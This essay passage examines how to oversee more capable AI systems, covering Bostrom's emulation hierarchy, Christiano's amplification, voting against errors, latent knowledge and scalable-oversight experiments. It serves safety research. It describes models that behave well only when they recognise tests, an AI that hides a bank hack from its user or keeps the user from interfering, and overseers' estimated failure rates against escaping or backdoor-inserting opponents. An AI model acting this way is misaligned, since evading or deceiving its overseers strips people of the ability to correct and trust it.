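A faulty copy may do little harm if the others catch its mistakes or outvote it. Bostrom fears that his hierarchy might fail to contain two kinds of corruption. Some flaws could pass every check and become visible only once the system is superintelligent, and power could corrupt the agents who rule it.

His hope that corrupted emulations would remain a small minority is reasonable for faults that the review panel notices. But once the panel approves a modification, most of the other emulations receive it, along with any flaw the panel missed. If each enhancement has a 2 per cent chance of carrying such a flaw, the chance that at least one gets through in fifty rounds is

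1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

Small changes can also add up, even if none of them would count as a flaw. Suppose values are compass directions and a panel notices any difference of more than one degree. If every round turns the population one degree the same way, and each panel compares the new emulations only with itself, the population will face the opposite direction after 180 rounds, even though no panel missed a change it could detect. A panel of original emulations would notice after the second round, as long as it could still understand the minds it was judging.

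Being outnumbered constrains a corrupt emulation much less at the top. The hierarchy with 1,024 workers contains 2,047 emulations, and only one of them is directly below the humans. A corrupt worker has ten layers of overseers above it. If the top overseer is corrupt, only the humans can stop it, and it can revert loyal emulations and choose what to report. The top copy in HCH has far less power to abuse, since she can only ask questions and write an answer, but her mistakes go straight into that answer.

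### How errors add up

Ordinary mistakes are much more common than corruption. If *n* parts each fail with probability *e*, independently of one another, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

A copy in HCH who receives ten answers, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, has a 9.6 per cent chance of receiving at least one wrong answer. Over 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 63 per cent. At the same error rate, the tree of 11,111 copies would make an average of about 11 mistakes per question.

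Some questions can tolerate errors like this. If a copy in the sea wall example counts 41 low houses in a street instead of 40, the estimate for the town barely changes. But a wrong lemma can ruin a whole proof.

Let *s* be the chance that an error in one subanswer makes the answer above it wrong too. If every copy asks ten questions, and *eₙ* is the error rate of HCHₙ, then while errors are rare

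*eₙ₊₁* ≈ *e* + 10 · *s* · *eₙ*.

Suppose a copy working alone errs 0.1 per cent of the time. If *s* is 5 per cent, the error rate with four levels of assistants is 0.19 per cent, and further levels never raise it above 0.2 per cent. If *s* is 20 per cent, the error rate with four levels is 3.1 per cent, and at first it roughly doubles with each further level. With ten questions per copy, errors die out if fewer than one in ten survives the step to the next level, and multiply if more do. This is roughly equivalent to Christiano's condition that checking must remove errors faster than it adds them.

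### Taking a majority

Christiano gave the name reliability amplification to the problem of combining several agents that usually work into a group that fails less often. Computer engineers have a standard method for this, which is to run a calculation three times and take the majority result. If each of three copies is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and wrong copies always agree, the majority is wrong with probability

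3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

An error rate of 10 per cent falls to 2.8 per cent, and one of 1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent.

Majority voting among copies can make up for the errors that amplification adds, provided each copy rarely errs. Suppose a team needs ten correct subanswers and takes each from a majority of three copies. If a copy errs 1 per cent of the time, the team fails about 0.3 per cent of the time, so the next model can be more reliable than the last. If a copy errs 5 per cent of the time, the team fails about 7 per cent of the time, and reliability falls with every round. The break-even error rate is a little above 3 per cent.

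Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that alternating the two kinds of amplification could raise both capability and reliability. He wrote that if it could not, cascading failures might make it impossible to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

Questions about what to do often have many acceptable answers, so there may be no majority for any one of them. In Christiano's version, three copies discuss the question and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. If one of the three is corrupt, the method helps only if the other two can recognise good proposals better than chance. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies cannot recognise good answers other than their own, voting will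 not reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent.

Long tasks are harder still. Three honest copies may begin with three different plans, and once they choose one, the other two copies may not understand it well enough to continue if its author fails. They would need to work out a shared plan that any of them could carry on. This discussion takes time they could have spent on the problem.

The members must also be about equally able. Two honest people who debate a malicious superintelligence will probably end up doing what it wants. This is a problem for Bostrom's hierarchy, because the emulations with the newest enhancement are the most likely to be corrupt and may also be the most persuasive.

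### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well when each step is small and has one right answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made separate calls to a small language model until one answer was three votes ahead of all the others. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

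If wrong calls always agree with one another, this rule picks the wrong move with probability

*e*³ / (*e*³ + (1 − *e*)³).

The voting rule reduces an error rate of one in a thousand to about one in a billion. Over the whole puzzle, single calls with the original error rate would make about a thousand mistakes, while with voting the chance of even one mistake is roughly 0.1 per cent. The system solved the puzzle perfectly. Longer tasks would not need many more votes per step, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

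However, the errors were not completely independent. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such moves, but there were many more when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. Such answers often meant that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, and discarding them removed some of the shared errors. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and a single step like that can cause a long task to fail.

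The researchers also gave the model the strategy, so it only had to carry out a known method. They have begun extending the system to tasks where agents must also propose and vote on ways to divide the work, and early results on multiplying large numbers are promising.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Suppose each copy is wrong on 1 per cent of questions, and half of these errors come from questions that mislead every copy. A majority of three will still be wrong on about 0.51 per cent of questions, and a majority of three thousand on 0.5 per cent. Voting makes a wrong answer more likely on questions that mislead most copies. If each copy has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 65 per cent of the time, and larger groups do worse.

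Copies of one person share all her blind spots, so a project might prefer to consult several people or several models. But even models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

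Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a mixed team may therefore make fewer mistakes, but voting may fail to correct a larger share of them. Shared errors also make one model a poor checker of another, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves.

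A test on Colombian law suggests that the problem remains. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

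These were multiple-choice tests, and a tempting wrong option may make errors coincide more than they would in open-ended answers. Still, the results make it hard to justify multiplying the error rates of different models as if their errors were independent. Designers of a structure that relies on voting would need to measure how often its members err on the same questions. They might also need to give the members different evidence or ask them in different ways, since adding members does not help with questions that mislead them all.

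### Traits that pass through training

Iterated amplification gives faults another way to spread, because each model learns from the output of a team that includes copies of the previous model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from training examples that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered enthusiastically about cats.

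Someone who read the training examples carefully would have found nothing to remove. If a harmful aim could spread as easily, inspecting the team's answers before distillation would not be enough to keep it out of the next model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is an efficient training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and learns a limited correction to them. A setting called the rank limits the correction's complexity. The trait passed on most strongly at intermediate ranks, which varied by animal, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters.

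The effect also depended on the opening instructions in each conversation. At one rank, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when it received the same opening instructions as in training. With no opening instructions, the figure was 13 per cent, not far above the 9 per cent before training. Some other instructions made the effect much stronger.

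A project that trains all of a model's parameters in each round therefore seems less at risk from this route, at least on the evidence from small models tested on their favourite animals. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in larger OpenAI models, but the company has not published how its training service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies. The dependence on context is only partly reassuring, because a test that uses different opening instructions could miss a trait that returns when the original instructions are used.

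### Messages that corrupt their readers

An accidental error does not tend to spread beyond the answers that depend on it, but a corrupted copy can try to corrupt the others. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses "attack" to mean any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating honestly with the person it is talking to. An attack might be a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Showing the argument to ten copies of the same person would not help, because it would persuade all of them.

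Security amplification is Paul Christiano's name for combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. It deals with messages that would corrupt the copied person every time, while reliability amplification deals with rare lapses that affect one copy at a time, such as a sudden urge to do harm that comes over her once in a million days.

An enemy could plant an attack in the original question, but a large tree might also come across one by chance. Suppose one message in 100 million is an attack, and each copy in a tree of 11,111 reads one new message. The chance that a single question leads to an attack is about 0.01 per cent. After 10,000 questions, the chance of at least one attack is 67 per cent.

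Errors could be a bigger problem on real questions than on a random sample of questions. A copy might ask for the most convincing case for some policy, and her assistants might search through thousands of arguments to find it. The argument they return could be convincing because it is sound or because it exploits a weakness in the reader. Limiting the depth of HCH does not prevent a search from finding the second kind of argument, and a copy who accepts it may pass it on to the copy above.

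### Workers who see only a few words

Christiano proposes defending against attacks by keeping every message too simple to contain one. Workers would use pointers, the labels that let them pass on data without opening it. His example is a person who fails whenever she reads the words "not playing solitaire". If each word goes to a separate worker, who answers questions about its meaning, the group might work out what the sentence means without anyone reading the whole phrase. An attacker would then have to get the workers to write the phrase themselves, and the workers could make this harder by varying their wording at random.

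To make the idea more precise, Christiano defines the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*),

where μ(*Q*) is the probability that he would produce *Q* if someone asked him for a random question. Let *k*_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and *k*₀ the complexity of the hardest questions that workers never need to split. If *k*₀ is smaller than *k*_A, and workers can split every harder question into simpler ones, then no worker ever has to read anything complex enough to corrupt her.

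By one definition, a subquestion is simpler than the original if it could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did [a] happen?", where [a] is a pointer, could be part of asking whether something caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Christiano calculated that if each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about the original, so that anyone who sees it has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing where it came from. He did not think this was the right definition of complexity, but he expected researchers could find a better one.

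He estimated that ten people could write about two million test questions in a year. If they deliberately looked for dangerous ones, he thought, this could be as informative as testing 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe relying on a set of 10⁸ possible messages and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. He did not know at what size between those figures attacks would begin to appear.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders wrote that these numbers correspond to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, 5 to 20 arbitrary lower-case letters, or 6 to 24 pixels of an image. Ought's experiments tested much less restricted workers, who could read several pages.

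Saunders also pointed out that with so few possible messages, developers could record the person's reply to each one in a table and replace her with it. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookups in this table could solve a problem should also doubt that the workers could. In his view, people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the system would learn that method instead of learning to reason from humans.

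### What short messages leave out

Some skills are lost when work is divided this way. Christiano's example, which he credits to Wei Dai, is someone who can translate between French and English but cannot explain how she does it. If no worker may see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system might only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepted such losses because he hoped the system could learn to use dictionaries, human experts and other outside sources safely.

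Christiano had some evidence that the approach could work for pictures. In an informal game, two players argue over what an image shows, and the judge may look at only one pixel. One player might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with a claim about the lines that form an ear, and continue until the players disagree about a single pixel. After three rounds, he believed that the honest player could win quite easily. A tree might run the same argument in reverse, starting from pixels and concluding that the picture shows a cat. This makes it plausible that a group can recognise a picture none of its members sees, although it would do so very differently from a person.

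In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argued that short messages would also damage corrigibility, which they were supposed to protect. Corrigibility here means, roughly, being helpful to a user and keeping the user in control. A person does this partly with knowledge about people that she cannot put into words. She uses it to guess what the user meant and to weigh the request against things the user would mind. A worker who sees only a few words at a time can use little of this knowledge. Dai expected such workers to take requests too literally, often without noticing that a sentence could mean something else.

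The system could study helpfulness from books or ask people about it, but Dai thought this only moved the problem elsewhere. If the system showed an outside expert long passages, it might corrupt the expert and then learn from the corrupted answers. Showing only short ones would not give it the expert's full understanding. He also asked what such workers would add over training a model directly on the same outside sources.

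Christiano replied that misunderstanding is different from corruption. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacks a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano considered this an easily avoided failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hack because it knew the user would want to stop it. He argued that an AI that understands its user poorly but welcomes correction can improve, so the workers need only enough understanding to begin that process, rather than a complete grasp of human values.

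Saunders became more nervous about the proposal. He thought workers who read whole documents might keep their common sense but would let corruption spread easily, though he suggested they could still be useful for limited tasks and a limited time. Christiano later wrote, in a note added to his original proposal, that he still found the basic approach plausible but that splitting messages in this way could not work on its own.

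The million-step puzzle shows what short messages can do. Meyerson and colleagues argue that confining agents to such narrow tasks would make them easier to audit and give them less opportunity to collude. But nobody was trying to corrupt the agents in their experiment, and the strategy was already explicit, whereas Dai's objection concerns tasks for which nobody can write an explicit strategy.

### Honest workers and a user whose values drift

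A group can also go wrong when every worker is honest and nobody sends an attack. Christiano describes a worker who asks one assistant what the user wants and another what would be best according to those values. The first gives an approximate answer, and the second treats it as exact. The second assistant's plan might then include keeping the user from interfering, since the user's corrections would get in the way of the values it was given. Christiano recommends asking instead what to do given a best guess about the user's values, so that the assistant knows the guess may be wrong and that it might be worth asking the user.

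One critic of the short-message proposal argued that the whole system would remain vulnerable even if its workers were safe. Workers who follow pointers and carry out small steps can together run any computer program, so they could run a harmful one without any of them reading it. As in the nerve-agent factory, the harm would lie in how the steps fit together. Short messages could make the harm harder to notice because they hide the overall purpose from everyone who might object.

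The people who use the system can change too. Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) describes a valet who brings the family photo albums to an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his fortune among his grandnephews. The valet can put certain photographs on top and so change the will without lying. A representative selection would be fairer, but if the billionaire's wishes are vague or contradictory, even a loyal valet has to decide what to emphasise.

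In the comments on Armstrong's post, Dai described an AI that honestly offers to explain the arguments for and against some moral view, but gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument. Its user could question it at length, receive only honest answers, and still end up convinced of something false. The AI would then be helping a user whose values had shifted slightly, and nothing would correct either of them. Dai feared that small errors of this kind could "snowball".

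Christiano agreed that corrigibility alone would not solve this, but considered it a less urgent problem. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries had done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they would not have endorsed. Dai expected AI to have a greater effect than any other change in how people communicate, because it would eventually mediate most conversations between them.

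This is close to the gradual corruption Bostrom feared, except that it happens to the humans with final authority. Bostrom's project could restore an emulation to an earlier state, but it could not restore the people who hold root access.

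## Can overseers judge minds that are more capable than they are?

Restoring an emulation to an earlier state helps only if someone notices that it has gone wrong. In Bostrom's hierarchy, the overseer who must notice is always less capable than the emulation. Bostrom saw several reasons why this oversight might not work.

### What a passed test can show

A project could try out a test for corrupted emulations on 200 ordinary emulations, 20 of which it already knows to be corrupt, and keep the test if it picks out nearly all of those 20 and few of the others. The project can't do the same for emulations with the newest enhancement, because it doesn't yet know which of them are loyal. As Bostrom puts it, a project can validate its tests only within the existing range of ability but has to apply them beyond it. The project could corrupt a few enhanced emulations on purpose and see whether the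 test catches them, but a flaw that arises by accident might look quite different.

A test also reveals little about a mind that recognises it. Suppose a corrupt emulation behaves well whenever it knows it is being tested, and it recognises 99 per cent of tests. The chance that it gives itself away at least once in a hundred tests is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If it recognises 99.9 per cent of tests, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. If it also behaves well whenever it is unsure, it passes every time. This is already a practical concern, because trained models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Even when such a model does well on tests, developers still have to find out how it behaves the rest of the time.

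Bostrom's remedy is permanent monitoring, which helps only if the supervisor understands what it sees. A supervisor could record every word exchanged by two mathematicians much better than itself without realising what they are planning.

Bostrom also left open how many levels down a supervisor must look. The gap in capability between adjacent levels is small so that nobody has to judge a mind far beyond their own, but a supervisor who looks three levels down faces three of those gaps at once.

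### Rule by the less capable

Bostrom remarks that the most capable people do not always rise to power, but that chimpanzees don't rule humans either. Many rulers have been somewhat less able than their subjects, but none by a gap as wide as the one between chimpanzees and humans. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theorists of government have never had to consider such a gap. They assume, without stating it, that rulers and their subjects think in roughly comparable ways, because this has always been true.

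Rost considers a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the role and must renew it periodically. This reverses Bostrom's arrangement, in which the less capable govern the more capable, but in both cases humans have final authority over a mind whose reasoning they may be unable to follow.

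Central banks show how such control normally works. A bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but its governor has to testify before legislators, who have economists to advise them, and politicians can replace the governor when the term ends. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. Rost argues that with a superintelligent AI the checks would weaken together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance independently. Three checks that each miss one serious failure in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their misses were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same failures.

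Better tools for reading an AI's internal workings would solve part of the problem. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. American courts have sentenced people using a risk score whose developer kept its workings secret, and disclosure could fix that. But disclosure would not help if an AI governs well because it can do things no human mind can.

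The power to override an AI is not enough if nobody can tell when to use it. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military emergency, and he resigned after sixteen days. The office worked as long as the other Romans could hold a dictator to the agreement. Rost adds that an AI might not have to break any agreement to gain power. Legislators who see it do well in one area may lawfully vote to give it another, and then another. In Bostrom's hierarchy, the humans with root access might similarly stop using their powers because the emulations always seem to know better. Even a loyal emulation might have a reason to bypass a supervisor who sees less than it does, because the supervisor would sometimes stop it by mistake.

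One could object that Rost's standards come from democratic theory, which already requires citizens to be able to understand and contest what their government does, so an incomprehensible ruler is bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions fare differently under the same standards, and that the failures reveal an assumption in the theory. This is a reasonable defence of the analysis as political theory, but a project trying to survive a dangerous period may care more about keeping control than about legitimacy. For Bostrom's purposes, the important part of the argument is that checks which look separate may depend on the same human judgement.

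Bostrom's layers can be seen as an attempt to keep each gap in capability small enough for ordinary supervision to work. Rost leaves for separate study designs in which several AIs check one another, but thinks they might remove the danger of relying on a single system. The humans in Bostrom's hierarchy could still judge only the nearest layers themselves.

### Capable enough, but informed enough?

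Iterated amplification is supposed to keep overseers from being less capable than the models they judge, because a person working with many copies of the current model should be at least as capable as the next model.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that an overseer can be smarter than the agent it judges and still judge it badly. A professor may give top marks to an essay that a much weaker student copied from a book the professor has never read. She could have written a better essay herself, but she doesn't know that he copied this one. If the student cares only about marks, she is teaching him to copy by rewarding it.

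In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what the overseer would need. He first rejects the requirement that the overseer's beliefs be more accurate than the model's on every question. Nobody can meet it, since even learning a true fact moves some of a person's other beliefs in the wrong direction. He asks instead whom an observer would trust. Let E₁ stand for the overseer's estimates, E₂ for the model's, and E for the observer's own. For any quantity *X*, the observer should expect

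E[*X* | E₁[*X*] = *x* and E₂[*X*] = *y*] = *x*.

For example, if the overseer expects a flood of three metres and the model expects four, an observer who knows both estimates should still expect three. The full definition requires the observer to keep deferring to the overseer given almost any other information about the two sets of estimates. The overseer would have to merit this deference while using only slightly more computing power than the model.

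The condition that an overseer be better informed than the model is demanding because the model may contain rules that work well for reasons nobody knows. An overseer who ignored those rules would be less well informed. Christiano suggests the overseer could look for hypotheses that connect the model's internal calculations with familiar things, and accept those that explain further facts. He hoped an idealised HCH might meet his condition, but thought the practical versions he listed would need additional ideas. The condition conflicts with his proposal to show workers only short messages, since a group whose members cannot use everything they know may no longer be better informed than the model.

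### Knowledge that stays inside the model

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a case where even a very capable overseer could fail. An AI operates the security system of a building that contains a diamond. The AI includes a model that predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they would rate best.

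People cannot follow most of these action sequences. After some of them, the camera would still show the diamond even though it was gone. To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow represent what happened to the diamond, but people see only the video. They need a way to get the rest of the information out of the model.

Developers could train an additional part, called a reporter, to read the model's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. A reporter that translates the results of those calculations into human terms would do well in this training, but a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer, would do equally well. Their answers would differ only when people are wrong, which is when developers most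 need the first reporter.

Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. If people label five of 1,000 scenes wrongly, the honest translator matches at most 995 labels, while a perfect simulation of human judgement matches all 1,000, so training would favour the simulation.

Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification may not be enough to solve this problem, even if it works as intended. People with AI assistants would understand more of what goes on in the building, so they could label harder scenes, and a reporter that simulated an unaided person would get those wrong. But training a neural network might discover useful patterns with much less computation than it takes to explain them to anyone. In their example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. Even an overseer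 with AI assistants could then remain ignorant of things the model has learned, if the overseer's budget were limited. A reporter that simulated this overseer would pass every test the overseer could set.

The seriousness of this objection depends on where the model's knowledge comes from. A model that learned only from an amplified team's answers would have had little chance to learn facts the team didn't know. But developers usually start with a model that has already learned from huge amounts of text or, in the diamond example, from records of what the camera showed. The team may then reason better than the model but still know less about the subject it is judging.

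An overseer that refused every plan it did not fully understand would give up many useful ones, which a less careful competitor might use. Christiano and colleagues want only truthful answers to plain questions about the world, without needing to know everything the model has worked out. If a truthful answer reveals that the diamond is gone, people can reject the plan without learning how the diamond disappeared.

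They also point out that understanding a finished model may be much easier than discovering everything it has learned. Suppose we all live in a simulation and aliens gave us its program. Working out its rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts of the program correspond to familiar objects might take only a few years. The right match might seem obvious once found, but the paper has no general method for recognising it in an arbitrary model.

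Another approach is to change the training so that it favours the honest translator even when both reporters give the same answers. Christiano and colleagues tried several such changes and found a way each could fail. In December 2021 they hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Others have since worked on it too. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which introduces one such project, notes that there is still no sure way to find out what a trained model believes, and that the most common method is some form of asking it.

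The 2021 paper describes failures that might occur, however, and its purpose was to find a method that would work even in the worst case. The paper calls it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the model already understands the scene. Whether training tends to produce such a reporter is partly an empirical question.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

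Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. If GPT-4 had only copied its teacher, it would have repeated the teacher's mistakes. On language tasks, it typically closed about half the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached when trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher got 60 per cent right and GPT-4 could reach 90, it would reach about 75 with the teacher's answers. It closed much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

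This is some evidence that a model can draw on its own knowledge even when its training answers contain errors. But a small model's errors may be harder to copy than a person's. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at simulating people's mistaken beliefs.

Later work still aimed to have weaker systems oversee stronger ones. In 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues discussed hierarchical supervision, and Anthropic's alignment team recommended research on recursive oversight, in which systems that have passed oversight help oversee the next ones. In 2026 Rost still summarized the evidence as showing that weaker supervisors can "partially" oversee stronger models. The strong model in the 2023 experiments also had no reason to resist its teacher, so those experiments did not test the case that worried Bostrom most.

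### Scoring an overseer and its opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, added an opponent. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and let many language models play both roles against one another. Each model gets two ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use: *O* for its skill as an overseer and *M* for its skill as the model under oversight. An overseer with rating *O* beats a model with rating *M* with probability

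1 / (1 + 10^((*M* − *O*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9 per cent of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise steadily, and level off once better play was impossible. The results fit this pattern in a simple counting game, in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a total and the first to reach 21 wins. Once models had found the best strategy, greater general ability no longer helped.

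With ratings like these, one can calculate whether to oversee a very capable model directly or through a chain. In a chain, the first overseer judges a slightly more capable model, which then oversees the next one, and every step has to succeed.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, but the game favours overseers, so that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Suppose too that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. With *n* equal steps, each overseer is 800/*n* − 400 points behind its opponent, and the chance that all of them succeed is

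[1 / (1 + 10^(2/*n* − 1))]ⁿ.

| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 10 | 86.3% | 23.0% |

Smaller steps make each judgement easier, but every additional step is another chance to fail, so adding steps beyond the fourth makes the chain less likely to succeed. This qualifies Bostrom's advice to take small steps. If the game gives overseers no advantage, so that oversight between equals would fail half the time, splitting a large gap into smaller ones lowers the chance of success. A single overseer has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, two in succession have 0.8 per cent and four have 0.3 per cent.

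On the same numbers, a supervisor in Bostrom's hierarchy would be less accurate when judging layers further down. If neighbouring layers are 200 points apart and supervisors have the same 400-point advantage, a supervisor judges correctly 76 per cent of the time one level down, 50 per cent two levels down and 24 per cent three levels down.

### How the overseers did

Engels and colleagues used four games that resemble parts of real oversight. They then estimated how often overseers would succeed against a final model 400 points above them in general ability if the process used the number of steps that worked best.

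| Game | What the overseer had to do | Who gained more from greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters was right | overseers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the one hidden opponent in a group, playing as five villagers | overseers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | notice a hidden flaw in a computer program | models under oversight | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | overseers | 9.4% |

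Debate has the highest estimated success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other three games, oversight would fail more than 86% of the time. The estimated success rates fall further as the model being overseen becomes more capable.

Some of the changes in ratings are encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did no better against them. Overseers also gained more from general ability than their opponents did in Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked. When the altered program worked, a stronger model was no more likely than a weaker one to get it past the overseer. The researchers conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more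 than its opponent.

These figures are only indirect evidence about Bostrom's or Christiano's design. The models played only single steps, and the researchers calculated the results of longer chains from straight lines fitted to the ratings. They treated the steps as independent, although an error at one step could make later errors more likely. The opponents had instructions to act against the overseer, and a model that acquired this aim in training might behave differently.

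The overseers also lacked most of the help that the two designs would give them. They could not pause an opponent, restore it to an earlier state or listen to its thoughts, as Bostrom's supervisors could, and they were not people assisted by many copies of the current model. The low success rates are therefore stronger evidence against relying on a weaker overseer alone than against giving that overseer better tools or more copies.

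Even a much better success rate might not be enough, because developers would need to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each repetition has an independent probability *p* of ending in a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *k* repetitions is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With a 10 per cent risk each time, the chance of having kept control falls below one half at the seventh repetition. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American safety standard for nuclear reactors that allows less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. They suggest that developers could also reduce the danger by introducing new models less often. At the same risk per generation, introducing them half as often would double the time before the chance of having kept control falls below one half.
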